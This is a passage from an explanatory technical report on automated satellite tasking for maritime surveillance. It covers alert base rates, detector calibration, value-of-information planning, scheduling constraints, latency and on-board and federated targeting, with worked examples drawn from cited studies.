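The user chooses the weight α. The experiment used α = 0.5 and L = 3.0 hours for every tip. A ship 6 km from its forecast position has a deviation of 1 − 3.0/6 = 0.50. With natural logarithms, its urgency is 1/(1 + 1.386) = 0.42, and its score is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.46. At 12 km, the score would be 0.58.

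The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm. With base 10, the urgency would be 0.62 and the first ship's score would be 0.56, so anyone who copies the formula with a fixed cut-off, such as 0.5, needs to know which base to use. Because L was the same for all four tips, urgency didn't affect their order.

The framework uses the score to rank tips that compete for a satellite, and the score is useful for that. It isn't the probability that the ship is doing anything wrong, because a captain who changed course to avoid a storm could also produce a score of 0.46.

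### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose a system checks 10,000 vessels a day, of which 10 are of interest. It flags 95% of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That gives 9.5 true alerts a day and about 100 false ones, so only about 9% of the alerts are true.

The odds calculation gives the same answer. Before the check, the odds that a given vessel is of interest are 1 to 999. An alert has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.01 = 95. This is strong evidence, but it raises the odds to only about 1 to 10.5.

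In a closed loop, each of these alerts can trigger an order for an image. If they all did, at the trawler order's placeholder price of $1,000 per radar image, the agency would spend about $109,000 a day, or $11,500 for each vessel of interest. Overall accuracy would not reveal this problem, because a program that never raised an alert would be right about 99.9% of the vessels.

Test results on balanced data can be similarly misleading. Vinge and colleagues achieved an AUC of 0.95 on a test set where half of the image patches contained a ship. Over the open sea, nearly all patches are empty, so the share of alerts that are true could be far lower than a reader would expect from the test.

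A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but causes more misses. Alternatively, the system can check each alert with another sensor before anyone acts on it, which is the main argument for tipping and cueing. If the second check has the same error rates and independent errors, about 9 true alerts and 1 false one remain. The errors are not independent if the first check flags ships whose AIS has gone quiet and the second looks for radar detections without an AIS match, because a broken transmitter triggers both. An optical image that shows whether the ship has its nets out would be a much better second check.

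### Calibration

These calculations assume that the detector's confidence figures and error rates are right. A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is correct, so about 800 of 1,000 matches with a confidence of about 0.80 should be correct. To check this, testers group past results by confidence and count the correct ones in each group. If only 600 of the 1,000 were correct, the trawler order's threshold of 0.80 would let through twice as many wrong matches as the agency expected.

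The testers could then correct the software so that it reports 0.60 instead of 0.80 for such matches. The correction holds only as long as new images resemble the ones used in the test.

A score between 0 and 1 may not be a probability. The confidence score on CogniSAT-6 averages two terms, one for position and one for size, which shrink as the mismatch grows. When the position error equals the tolerance, the position term is 0.37. That value comes from the formula, not from a count of right and wrong matches, so it would be a mistake to use it in Bayes' rule as a 37% chance.

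Detectors often give no warning when they meet something new. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, trained radar classifiers on two of three ship types (cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels), then showed them all three to see whether confidence would drop for the unfamiliar type. Using a neural network's usual confidence score to separate unfamiliar ships from familiar ones, the best AUC ranged from 0.42 to 0.75, depending on the missing type and the dataset. A value below 0.50 means the classifier tended to be more confident about ships of the unfamiliar type than about the ones it knew.

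A common remedy is to run the network several times with random parts disabled and see how much its answers vary. In this test, that method did little better than guessing. Measuring how far an image lies from the training examples worked much better in some cases, with an AUC of up to 0.88, but it was no better than chance for tankers in one of the two datasets.

### Accuracy outside the training conditions

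A detector's error rates also change when it is used in a new place or with a new sensor. Awais and colleagues trained classifiers on images from the European Sentinel-1 radar satellites, with a resolution of about 20 m, and tested them on much sharper images from the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3. The most accurate classifier scored 64.5% by labelling almost every ship as cargo, in a test set where 64.5% of the ships were cargo ships. It recognised none of the tankers or fishing vessels, so it would have been useless for finding the trawler T.

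Balanced accuracy, which averages the results for each type, was 33.3%, the same as guessing among three types. In the other direction, from Gaofen-3 to Sentinel-1, the best classifier reached 46%. When training and test images came from the same dataset, the best results were 73% for Gaofen-3 and 53% for Sentinel-1, so this kind of classification is hard even under good conditions.

Finding an object is easier than naming its type, but detectors still make many errors. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) tested four vehicle detectors on aerial photographs of Utah. Detectors trained on photographs of New Zealand had an average precision of 53% to 63%, a measure that penalises both missed vehicles and false alarms. Those trained on a large public image collection scored 50% to 71%. General-purpose detectors,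 which search for whatever object a user names, scored only 9% to 18%.

Fang and colleagues partly fixed this by generating artificial images in the style of Utah and training the detectors on them, which raised the scores to between 67% and 76%. This required real photographs of Utah, but people only had to mark whether each one contained a vehicle, which is far quicker than marking every vehicle.

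The drop can also be small. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness on Inland Waterways* (2025) reports that ship detectors trained on the Lower Mississippi typically lost only 2–5% on other inland waterways. Software also linked every satellite detection in six images to the correct AIS track, though this result covers only vessels that were broadcasting. The detectors may have lost little because rivers look more alike than New Zealand and Utah do. The size of the drop is hard to predict, so a team that moves a detector to a new area should measure its error rates there before relying on it.

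An outdated detection rate is especially harmful when the system finds nothing. Suppose the detector in the port example finds only 60% of the ships at port A, because they differ from its training images, while the software still assumes 90%. The empty image should have left A's probability at 63%, well ahead of every other place. The software instead calculates 30%, ranks B first and may spend the next image on the wrong port.

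## Choosing and scheduling the next observation

After the empty image of port A, the estimated probability that the ship is at B is 0.42, compared with 0.30 for A, 0.18 for C and 0.11 for elsewhere. The system can now order another image. B, the most probable place, is the best choice here, but only if the sky over it is likely to be clear. In general, the best choice depends on how much each image would reveal, what it costs, whether a satellite can take it in time, and whether anyone would act differently after seeing it.

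### Value of information

The value of information is the benefit an observation should bring on average, calculated before the observation is made. The benefit can be less uncertainty or a better decision. The reduction in uncertainty is easier to calculate because it requires only the current estimate and the detector's error rates.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

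X is the unknown, here the ship's location, and p(x) is the probability that the ship is at location x. The sum runs over all possible locations, and the result is in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely locations have 2 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. The current estimate has 1.83 bits, so it is only a little better than having no idea which of the four locations is right.

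The value of an image is then the expected reduction in entropy, also known as information gain or mutual information:

I(X; M) = H(X) − H(X | M)

M is the result of the image, and H(X | M) is the entropy that remains afterwards, averaged over the possible results. Take an image of B, with the same detector as before (90% detection rate, 5% false alarms). The chance of a detection is 0.42 × 0.90 + 0.58 × 0.05 = 0.41. A detection would raise B's probability to 0.93 and leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty. An empty result has a probability of 0.59 and would leave 1.73 bits. The average is 0.41 × 0.47 + 0.59 × 1.73 = 1.22 bits, so the image should remove 1.83 − 1.22 = 0.61 bits. The same calculation for the other ports gives:

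| Next image | Chance of a detection | Bits left after a detection | Bits left after an empty result | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 41% | 0.47 | 1.73 | 0.61 |
| A again | 30% | 0.68 | 1.55 | 0.54 |
| C | 20% | 1.02 | 1.53 | 0.40 |

These are averages, and a single result can increase the uncertainty. Before the first image of A, the estimate had an entropy of 0.99 bits, and the expected reduction from the image was 0.41 bits. But the image showed no ship, and the entropy rose to 1.83 bits. The image was still useful because the system had been too confident that the ship was at A.

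A common shortcut is to choose the observation whose result is hardest to predict. *Finding optimal measurement sequences for broken or constrained measuring devices* (Loxley, 2026) shows that this is equivalent to maximising information gain when the result depends only on the true state, with no random errors. The shortcut fails when the detector is unreliable. A detector that reported ships at random would have the least predictable results, so the shortcut would favour it even though its images would be worthless. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) describes a milder version of the problem with temperature sensors in a building. The shortcut tends to pick sensors at the edge of the area, which waste part of their range on places outside it.

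The table also assumes clear skies. Suppose there is a 50% chance that cloud will hide port B completely. A cloudy image would remove no uncertainty, so the expected reduction for B halves to 0.31 bits, and a second look at A becomes the best choice. Any chance of cloud above about 11% puts B behind A, if A is sure to be clear. With a 50% chance of cloud, the value of B drops further, to 0.21 bits, if the software can't distinguish a cloudy image from an empty port.

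The figure for A assumes that the detector's errors in the two images are independent. If half of its misses have a lasting cause, such as the crane that hides the ship's berth, a detector that has just missed the ship at A would find it in only 47% of second images. The expected reduction for A falls from 0.54 to 0.17 bits. With both the cloud and the crane, the ranking becomes C (0.40), B (0.31) and A (0.17), so the system should photograph C, the port least likely to hold the ship.

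Price matters too. If an image of B costs $2,000 and one of C costs $1,000, C offers more bits per dollar even under clear skies. According to Dhingra and colleagues, CASTT's planning software weighs the expected value of information against cost and requirements such as resolution, and can take cloud forecasts into account.

Entropy measures how confident the system is, not whether it's right. *Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Sensor Selection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) describes software that learns to choose between a camera and a laser scanner for tracking small vessels in ports. Its training rewards it for reducing the entropy of its own estimate and includes no explicit penalty for errors in the vessel's position. If the assumed error rates are wrong, a system trained this way can earn a high reward by becoming confident about the wrong place. A system that always chooses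 the highest-scoring observation may also never check places it wrongly considers empty, so some designs reserve some observations for exploration, as a later section explains.

### Looking more than one step ahead

A greedy method picks the best single observation each time. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) recounts that the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed such a rule in the 1950s. His rule was to keep doing the experiment with the greatest expected gain in information until the total gain reached a chosen target.

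Greedy choices can waste later opportunities. Suppose a satellite passing today can photograph either A or B, and tomorrow's satellite can photograph only B. The greedy method takes B today, because 0.61 is more than 0.54, and then has to take B again tomorrow. The two images together should remove 0.81 bits. Taking A today and B tomorrow should remove 1.03 bits, although today's image is worth less. (Both totals assume clear skies, independent errors and a ship that stays where it is.)

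Loxley analyses a device that searches for a number between 0 and 1 by reporting whether it lies to the left or right of a chosen point. The device stops working after its first "left". With up to two measurements, the greedy method puts the first point in the middle, which gives 1 bit and a 50% chance of a second measurement that gives another, for an expected total of 1.5 bits. The best plan puts the first point at one third. The first answer then gives only 0.92 bits, but the device has a two-in-three chance of still working, so the expected total is 1.58 bits. With up to seven measurements, the best plan gives an expected 3 bits and the greedy method just under 2.

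The trawler order creates a similar problem. After three empty radar images in a row, the system needs the duty officer's approval to continue, so an empty image can bring the search closer to its end. A planner that took this into account would sometimes choose an image more likely to show a vessel over one with a slightly higher information gain.

The standard mathematical description of such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Online Planning for Sparse Ground Target Search from a High-Altitude UAV* (2026) lists its parts, which for the ship would be as follows:

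- the possible states of the world, such as the ship's location
- the actions, such as photographing port B
- the observations, such as a detection or an empty result
- a transition model, which gives the chance that the ship moves from one place to another
- a sensor model, which gives the detector's error rates
- a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards

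"Partially observable" means that the system observes only evidence about the state, not the state itself. It works from a belief, which is the estimate described in the previous section. A solution to a POMDP is a policy, a rule that gives the best action for each possible belief.

Finding the exact solution is practical only for small problems. With ten candidate places and two possible results per image, a plan for three images has to specify seven choices: the first image, the second after each result, and the third after each pair of results. That makes 10⁷ possible plans. For five images there are 31 choices and 10³¹ plans. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last image, avoids listing every plan, but it still has to evaluate every belief the system could reach.

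The number of states is just as much of a problem. If each of 20 ports may or may not contain a ship of interest, there are about a million combinations. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, note that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, and the planning effort grows exponentially with the number of states. They found an efficient exact method for a single sensor whose readings form a chain in time, each depending directly only on its neighbours. But they also proved that even a slight generalisation, to several correlated sensors, makes the problem intractable.

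Planners therefore approximate. One method, POMCP, draws a possible location from the current belief, simulates a sequence of images and their results, and repeats this many times, favouring sequences that turn out well. It needs a simulator of the ship and the sensor but no explicit table of probabilities. Another approach simplifies what the planner has to consider. *POMDPs for Autonomous Science Exploration* (Guirguis, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner for geological exploration that branches on inferred physical properties instead of every possible raw sensor reading. The planner reached 80% of the performance of an idealised "oracle" and gained 2.5 times as much information as the best planner that assumed error-free observations.

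A third approach is to do most of the computation in advance. *Learning-Based Planning for Improving Science Return of Earth Observation Satellites* (Breitfeld, Candela and colleagues, 2025) simulates a satellite that sees part of its path ahead through one sensor and decides when to use a second, more valuable one. Each use of the second sensor drains 5% of the battery, which recharges by 1% per time step, so that sensor has to stay off about 80% of the time. The satellite looked for clear sky in one test and storms in the other. The most valuable targets earned 100 points, middling ones 10 and poor ones 1.

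| Method | Clear sky | Storms |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.9% | 14.1% |
| Best greedy rule | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Learned planning (Q-learning) | 98.7% | 94.7% |

The percentages are shares of the points that a planner with complete data on the path would have earned. That planner couldn't run on a real satellite, because it needs data on what lies beyond the range of the forward sensor. Q-learning instead uses past satellite data to build a table of how well each action has worked out in the long run. In the clear-sky test, the learned planner never used power on fully cloudy targets, while the best greedy rule did so 4% of the time.

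This is good evidence that planning ahead helps when power is scarce, but the best greedy rule still earned more than four fifths of the possible points. The simulation left out the time and energy needed to turn the sensor. It also gave each target a fixed score, whereas in an intelligence problem the value of the next image changes with every result.

### When the greedy choice has a guarantee

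Under certain conditions, the greedy method can't do very badly. The main one is submodularity, a precise form of diminishing returns: an extra observation adds at least as much to a small set of observations as it would to a larger set containing the small one. If F(S) is the information from a set S, and T is a larger set that includes S, then for any further observation x:

F(S + x) − F(S) ≥ F(T + x) − F(T)

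Krause and Guestrin's 2012 paper applies an older theorem to this case. If F is submodular and never decreases when the system adds an observation, then choosing L observations greedily gives at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best set of L. If the best three images would remove 1.2 bits of uncertainty, the greedy three would remove at least about 0.76. Krause and Guestrin also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

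Information gain isn't always submodular. Suppose a ship is equally likely to be at either of two berths on Monday, and equally likely to be at either on Tuesday, whatever it did on Monday. The question is whether it moved. Monday's image alone gives no information about that, and neither does Tuesday's, but together they settle it. A greedy method would value each image at zero and might order neither. (This is a version of the counterexample in the paper, which uses two coin tosses.)

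The guarantee does hold if the observations are independent once the hidden state is known. In the port example, the detector's errors in different images would have to be independent of each other, and the crane breaks this condition. The system could restore it by treating the crane as part of the hidden state, but the 63% guarantee would then apply to information about the ship and the crane together, and the user only cares about the ship.

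The guarantee also requires that all observations cost the same. When costs differ, choosing the most information per dollar is not enough by itself to keep the guarantee. Krause and Guestrin's version starts from every possible set of three observations, adds to each set by the information-per-dollar rule, and selects the best result. The number of calculations grows with the fifth power of the number of candidates, compared with the square for the simple method. For 100 candidates, that is roughly 10 billion calculations instead of 10,000. A faster method guarantees half as much, about 32%.

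The theorem also assumes that every candidate remains available until the method chooses it, but a satellite pass is available only for a limited time, as the example of today's and tomorrow's satellites shows. In addition, the theorem applies to a set of observations fixed in advance, while a closed loop chooses each image after seeing the previous result.

Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) studied that step-by-step case in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*. If tests never err, greedy information gain is close to the best plan, needing on average at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many tests, where p is the probability of the least likely possibility. That bound doesn't hold when tests can err. Golovin and colleagues constructed problems in which the ratio grows almost in proportion to the number of possibilities because, as with the two berths, some tests are useful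 only in combination.

The remedy keeps the greedy method but changes the score. It counts pairs of possibilities that would give different answers to the question, weights each pair by its probabilities, and picks the test that is expected to eliminate the most weight per unit of cost. This restores the guarantee that the cost is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times the minimum, even if the errors are correlated. But if p is 1%, that bound is about 10 times the minimum, so the search could still be inefficient.

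In practice, the 63% figure is most useful for checking other software. If a planner's chosen set has 1.2 times the information of the greedy set, and the conditions hold, the planner has achieved at least 76% of the optimum. A tester can calculate this without knowing the optimum.

### Reducing uncertainty and serving a decision

So far the score has been in bits, but people usually want information to decide what to do. Krause and Guestrin's 2014 paper defines the alternative, decision-theoretic value of information. An observation's value is the expected benefit of the best action given its result, averaged over the possible results, minus the expected benefit of the best action without the observation.

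Suppose a coastguard will send its only boat to one port and wants the best chance of meeting the ship. Without another image it would choose B and be right 42% of the time. After an image of B, it would go to B on a detection and to A otherwise, and would be right 66.1% of the time. After a second image of A, it would go to A on a detection and to B otherwise, and would be right 66.8% of the time. The image of A is slightly better for this decision, although the image of B gives more information. (This again assumes clear skies and independent errors.)

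The difference can be much larger. Say the coastguard's rules allow it to send the boat only to B, and only if the probability that the ship is there is at least 95%. A detection at B would raise the probability to only 93%, so the boat would stay in harbour whatever the result. The most informative image available therefore has no value for this decision.

A second detection at B would raise the probability to 99.6%, enough to send the boat. The two images are valuable only together. Krause and Guestrin proved that decision value isn't submodular, even in very simple models, because it may take several observations to justify changing an action. A greedy planner that scored images by decision value would give every image here a zero and never collect any.

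Scoring by information has the opposite weakness, since the planner can use its observations on details that don't matter. In an example adapted from Golovin and colleagues, a ship is equally likely to be at any of 100 ports, each image checks one port without error, and the only question is whether the ship is at port 100. One image of port 100 answers the question, but a method that tries to eliminate as many locations as possible rates all the ports equally and may take about 50 images on average.

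The simplest fix for that example is to define X as whether the ship is at port 100, instead of as its full location. The standing order can help by stating which decision the answer is for, how sure the user has to be, and by when. A planner can then use information gain to choose among images while it is still far from the required probability, and use decision value to recognise when another image would no longer change the decision. Someone still has to assign values to right and wrong actions, and those values are often disputable. Scoring images in bits avoids that dispute, but it treats all uncertainty as equally important.

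### Fitting observations into a schedule

A ranked list of images still has to be made into a plan that a satellite can carry out. A satellite in low orbit can view a given place for only a minute or two per pass, and not on every orbit. It can turn to point sideways, but turning ("slewing") takes time, and both turning and imaging use power.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Adaptive Heuristic Search for Agile Earth Observation Satellite Scheduling*, write these limits as equations. Each image has to start late enough to fall inside its visibility window and finish before the window closes. The next image can't begin until the satellite has finished the last one and turned to the new target. The energy for all the imaging and turning has to stay within what the satellite has available. For turning through an angle θ, with maximum speed ω and acceleration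 a, the time is:

- 2√(θ/a), if θ is at most ω²/a, because the satellite has to start braking before it reaches full speed
- θ/ω + ω/a, for larger angles

Suppose a satellite can turn at up to 1 degree per second and accelerate at 0.25 degrees per second squared. A 2-degree turn takes 5.7 seconds and a 30-degree turn takes 34 seconds. If each image takes one second, the satellite can take only three images spaced 30 degrees apart in an 80-second window, even if users have requested more.

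Users therefore compete, and the scheduler needs a rule for choosing between them. A common objective, which this scheduler also uses, is to maximise the sum of priority times image quality over all scheduled requests. Priorities run from 1 to 10, with 10 the highest. If image quality is equal, two requests at priorities 5 and 6 beat one at priority 10, because their priorities add up to 11. The trawler order may not displace orders at the top two priorities, and a scheduler that only adds up scores could break this rule. To follow it, the scheduler would have to place requests at those two priorities first and consider the trawler order only for the remaining capacity.

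The scheduler by Wang, Liu and colleagues uses a language model only to write a formula for scoring candidate images and to revise it twice during the search. Ordinary software builds the schedule and rejects anything that breaks the time or energy limits. A revision takes effect only if it produces better schedules in paired trials. In simulations with three satellites and 50 to 200 requests over 24 hours, the total benefit was 4.3% to 9.6% higher than with the best of five standard methods. The advantage was greater when requests competed more closely for the same windows.

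These tests used fixed lists of requests and fixed windows. In a closed loop, new requests arrive while the schedule is running, and cloud can spoil images that the schedule depends on. The paper leaves such changes to future work.

The scheduler in *An Automated Tip-and-Cue Framework for Optimized Satellite Tasking and Visual Intelligence* comes closer to a closed loop because it starts from tips. Its test used 104 requests covering five and a half hours off the US East Coast. Four came from the ships that had strayed from their forecast positions, and the other 100 were rectangles at random places with random priorities. The three simulated satellites, two SkySats and a Jilin-1, followed the real satellites' orbits. Each passed over the area once, for 80 to 87 seconds.

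The scheduler first ranks the requests by a combination of their value and how little their windows overlap with those of other requests. It then looks for the longest run of requests from the top of the list that fit together, adjusting the imaging times to raise the total value and keep images on the same satellite far enough apart. Finally, it rechecks the rejected requests and adds any that fit into the remaining gaps.

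Only 85 of the 104 requests were possible, because no satellite passed in time for the other 19 images to have any value. The scheduler fitted in 81 to 83 of the 85, depending on how it weighted value against overlap. Its last step added 14 to 17 of them. The total value varied by less than 0.3% across the weightings, and the schedule with the highest total had only 81 images.

So the scheduler found room for nearly everything that was possible, but the test was easy in some ways. It allowed cloud cover of up to 100%, so even a completely overcast image was acceptable. It also allowed viewing angles of up to 90 degrees from straight down, which excludes nothing, because the line of sight from a satellite 500 km up misses the Earth beyond about 68 degrees. A separate resolution limit of 1 m per pixel would still rule out very distant views. The satellites took 81 to 83 images in 248 seconds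 of passes, or about one every three seconds. The test set the imaging time at one second, which left about two seconds for each turn. If each turn took nine seconds instead, the three passes would have room for only about 26 images.

The feedback step exists only as a design. The framework is supposed to compare each new image with earlier ones, calculate a relevance score and create a new tip if the score is high enough. The paper gives the formulas but reports no run in which an image led to another request. Its example with a real image began with an AIS tip about a container ship, *HMM Garnet*. The image came from the European satellite Sentinel-2, which happened to pass over at a suitable time. Sentinel-2 follows a fixed imaging plan, so the framework hadn't ordered the image, and the satellite's best resolution is 10 m, much coarser than the 1 m limit in the scheduling test. The experiment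 therefore tests the steps from tip to schedule, while the CASTT demonstration remains the better evidence for a complete loop.

### Where the time goes

An optimal schedule can still deliver the image too late. Dhingra and colleagues studied the delay in two ways and got very different results.

The first study modelled the fastest possible service. It used the real orbits of the satellites belonging to CASTT's seven operators, along with a commercial network of ground stations, and assumed a request for an image of one place every hour for a week. For each request, it calculated how soon each satellite could receive the command from a ground station, then take the image, then send it down, and used the fastest satellite's time as the delay.

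With all seven operators, the median delay from request to delivery was 85 minutes. The fastest single operator, A, had a median of 141 minutes, and the slowest had 529. The improvement was even greater for the longest delay, which was five times as long with operator A alone as with all seven.

The model assumed that every satellite carried the same sensor and that the first opportunity at each stage could be used. It therefore left out cloud cover, other customers and the operator's planning process.

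The second study measured what an operator actually offered. For two weeks, Auria's software queried Operator A every hour for the images of three target areas that it could order. Some opportunities disappeared from the list well before the satellite arrived. For each opportunity, Dhingra and colleagues recorded the shortest notice at which it could still be ordered.

| Notice needed before the image (hours) | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
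|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Median | 34.2 | 47.6 | 32.0 |
| Longest | 84.0 | 145.3 | 79.0 |

These figures cover only the time from request to collection, while the modelled figures also include delivery, so the gap is larger than it looks. Even with delivery left out, the medians are 14 to 20 times the 141 minutes modelled for Operator A.

The bottleneck in this case is the operator's ordering process. CASTT's own steps take under five seconds, so speeding them up would save almost nothing from a wait of more than a day. More satellites wouldn't help much either if the operator still stopped taking orders a day before each pass. A contract that lets urgent requests displace others at short notice could help much more, and Dhingra and colleagues expect that suitable contracts could cut the delay to the limit set by orbits and ground stations. The evidence comes from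 one operator, three places and two weeks, so other operators may be much faster or slower. A government that commands its own satellites doesn't have to wait on a commercial operator's ordering process, though its users still compete with each other.

The delay matters much more for a ship under way than for one in port. At the tip-and-cue framework's discount of about 18% an hour, an image of a ship under way would keep 75% of its value after 85 minutes, but only about 0.1% after 34 hours. The ship in the port example has a 10% chance of leaving on any given day, so if it is at port B when the system places the order, it has an 86% chance of being there 34 hours later. With delays like Operator A's, an automated loop can monitor ports, but it will usually lose track of a ship at sea.

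## Where the decision is made: on the ground, on the satellite or across operators

CASTT chooses its next image on the ground, where software can use old images, AIS records and large computers, and a person can stop an order before the command goes up to the satellite. This adds a delay, which two other designs can shorten. A satellite can analyse its own image and point its camera accordingly, or an alert from one owner's satellite can become a request to another owner's.

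### On board: Dynamic Targeting

The on-board design goes back to Earth Observing One (EO-1), a NASA satellite that began analysing its own images in 2004. Its processor was slow, and Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025) recall in *Multi-Asset New Observing Systems Flight Demonstration* that separating the materials mixed in each pixel took hours. Newer processors can run a neural network on an image in tens of seconds or less, so a satellite can act on the result before it has flown past the place in the image.

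NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) calls this Dynamic Targeting. The first flight test was in mid-July 2025 on CogniSAT-6, the small satellite that also ran the ship-matching program described earlier. According to JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025), the aim was to avoid clouds, which block the view of optical satellites up to two thirds of the time.

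Ideally, one sensor would look ahead while another looked down. CogniSAT-6 has only one camera, so the whole satellite has to tilt:

1. The satellite tilts forward by 40 to 50 degrees and photographs the area about 500 km ahead.
2. A neural network identifies the clouds in the image.
3. The program measures how much cloud lies in each strip that the camera could photograph, and picks the strip with the least.
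4. It looks up the sideways angle for that strip in a table that the team calculated on the ground.
5. The satellite, which is already tilting back, turns to that angle and photographs the strip as it passes over.

The time available depends on the angle of the first tilt. *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) gives 60 seconds for 40 degrees, 74 seconds for 45 and 90 seconds for 50. Project lead Steve Chien gave a range of 50 to 90 seconds in SpaceNews' *Using AI to scan the Earth* (2025). Turning the satellite takes most of that time.

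The flights exposed problems that the team had to fix from the ground. The camera reads out its colours one after another, and at a 50-degree tilt they no longer lined up, so the team switched to a classifier that needs only one band. The Earth's rotation also moves the ground by up to 42 km in 90 seconds, so the place straight ahead in the first image is no longer straight below when the satellite arrives. The table of angles corrects for this.

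These flights are good evidence that a satellite can complete the loop by itself in about a minute. But its choice was narrow, because it picked the strip to photograph from a table that people had prepared. According to JPL's article, the satellite also cancels the image if the scene is cloudy. Neither the article nor the flight report states how often the satellite chose correctly or how many more clear images it obtained.

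The best operational figure comes from another satellite, Japan's GOSAT-2. *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) notes that GOSAT-2 routinely uses a forward-looking camera to steer its main sensor away from cloud. This gave it 1.8 times as many clear-sky observations.

JPL planned to look for storms next, then fires and eruptions. Results for these uses come from simulations, such as the storm test by Breitfeld and colleagues. *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025) found a large gain for volcanic plumes, provided the classifier was good.

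A more recent flight tested recognition rather than pointing. According to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja w satelicie NASA. Rozpoznaje, co widzi z kosmosu*, JPL and the satellite company Loft Orbital used a general model for images and text on the satellite YAM-9 to identify features such as roads and bridges. The model scored 88.2% in ground tests on about 7,960 images, but had processed only two images in orbit when the article appeared.

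### Looking half an hour ahead

A satellite that can see only a minute ahead may use up its power or storage just before it reaches something important. Geostationary weather satellites, which stay above the same part of the Earth, could provide a longer view. In *Dynamic Targeting of Satellite Observations Using Supplemental Geostationary Satellite Data*, Kangaslahti, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) simulated flights of 30 to 35 minutes in which a satellite could take only 100 images. Their planner used the geostationary data to decide how many images to reserve for each stretch of the flight, then used the satellite's own forward view to choose the exact targets.

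| Task | Best planner with on-board data only | Planner with geostationary data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear sky anywhere | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| Clear sky, with densely populated places worth more | 52.0% | 72.8% |
| Clear sky, with 20 known target areas worth more | 64.9% | 63.3% |
| Storms | 47.5% | 67.2% |

The percentages are shares of an upper bound that ignores the time the sensor takes to turn. The longer view improved results by about 40% where valuable targets were rare and clustered. It made almost no difference where good targets were common, or where the planner already had their locations. The geostationary cloud maps agreed with the reference data only about 80% of the time, but this was enough to show where along the flight to take more images. The agreement hardly changed when the maps were up to 35 minutes old.

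This weakens the case for deciding everything on board. With half an hour's notice, a ground station could plan and send up a command just in time, an option that Kangaslahti and colleagues intend to study. A person might then have time to intervene. But the weather data had pixels 2 to 4 km wide, so in a ship search the data could only help the planner avoid cloud.

### Across operators: Federated Autonomous MEasurement

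The satellite that detects an event is often not the next one to pass over it. Between 2004 and 2017, EO-1 was part of several early "sensor webs", in which data from one sensor directs another. Zilberstein, Candela and Chien (2025) report in *Federated Autonomous Operations* that over 30% of the images of volcanoes taken this way captured active heat, more than ten times the rate of blind monitoring. Using a coarse sensor with global coverage to direct sharper ones doubled how often the sharper ones observed flooding. These systems had no good way to replace a request that failed or to settle conflicts between users.

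JPL's Federated Autonomous MEasurement project (FAME) is meant to add both. "Federated" means that the satellites have different owners who cooperate without a common commander. Users and the satellites' own software can submit requests to a shared pool.

A user might want a heat image of a volcano every day and, if it becomes active, as many images as possible. The system stores this as two sets of requests, with a condition for moving from the first to the second. When operator A's satellite detects heat, its software sends a short alert. This meets the condition, so the daily requests lapse and the urgent ones enter the pool. A scheduler finds that operator B's satellite will pass over soonest and sends B the request. B decides whether to fit it in. If B declines, or if cloud or a fault spoils the image, the scheduler issues a replacement request.

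At night, a quiet volcano and one hidden by cloud look the same in a heat image, so a condition that stops the urgent requests when no heat is visible could end them during an eruption. Zilberstein and colleagues would limit such requests to times when the image can show the difference.

NASA JPL lists targets of seven spacecraft by spring 2026, 20 by late 2027 and, as a stretch goal, 60 by summer 2028. In May 2025 the team was preparing three. *Ubotica and Open Cosmos collaborate with NASA JPL* (Byrne, 2026), a company announcement, reports that by April 2026 the partners expected to start that summer with six, including CogniSAT-6 and Accenture-1. Loft Orbital announced flight demonstrations from June 2026, and Mission Control added its Persistence mission in *New Collaboration with NASA’s Jet Propulsion Laboratory*. No public count shows how many spacecraft had joined by October 2026.

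Chien and colleagues expect radar satellites to take part as "task only" sensors, which don't analyse their images on board and can only respond to requests.

### Competing requests and refusals

Zilberstein and colleagues describe three ways to divide requests among operators. In the simplest, a central program assigns requests using only the satellites' orbits, with no guarantee that the operators will carry them out. In the second, the operators' software negotiates an allocation. In the third, operators bid for requests through a central auctioneer and don't have to communicate with each other.

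Whichever method the scheduler uses, each owner decides what its own satellites do. The scheduler has data on every satellite's orbit and instruments, but not on its remaining power or storage, so it can only send requests to the owners.

The team tested the negotiated version in ten simulations of 108 satellites, each with a different owner, and 3,000 to 5,000 requests a day for images of cities. It fulfilled 79% of the requests. When the user sent every request to every owner, the figure was 64%, partly because several satellites took the same image. When the user divided the requests among the owners, it was 69%.

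The gain is substantial, but the test left out much of what makes federation difficult. It had a single user, counted every request equally, and kept the list of requests fixed during the day. No owner turned down a request it had room for. The test shows that coordination avoids duplicates, but not how the system would choose between a flood and an eruption.

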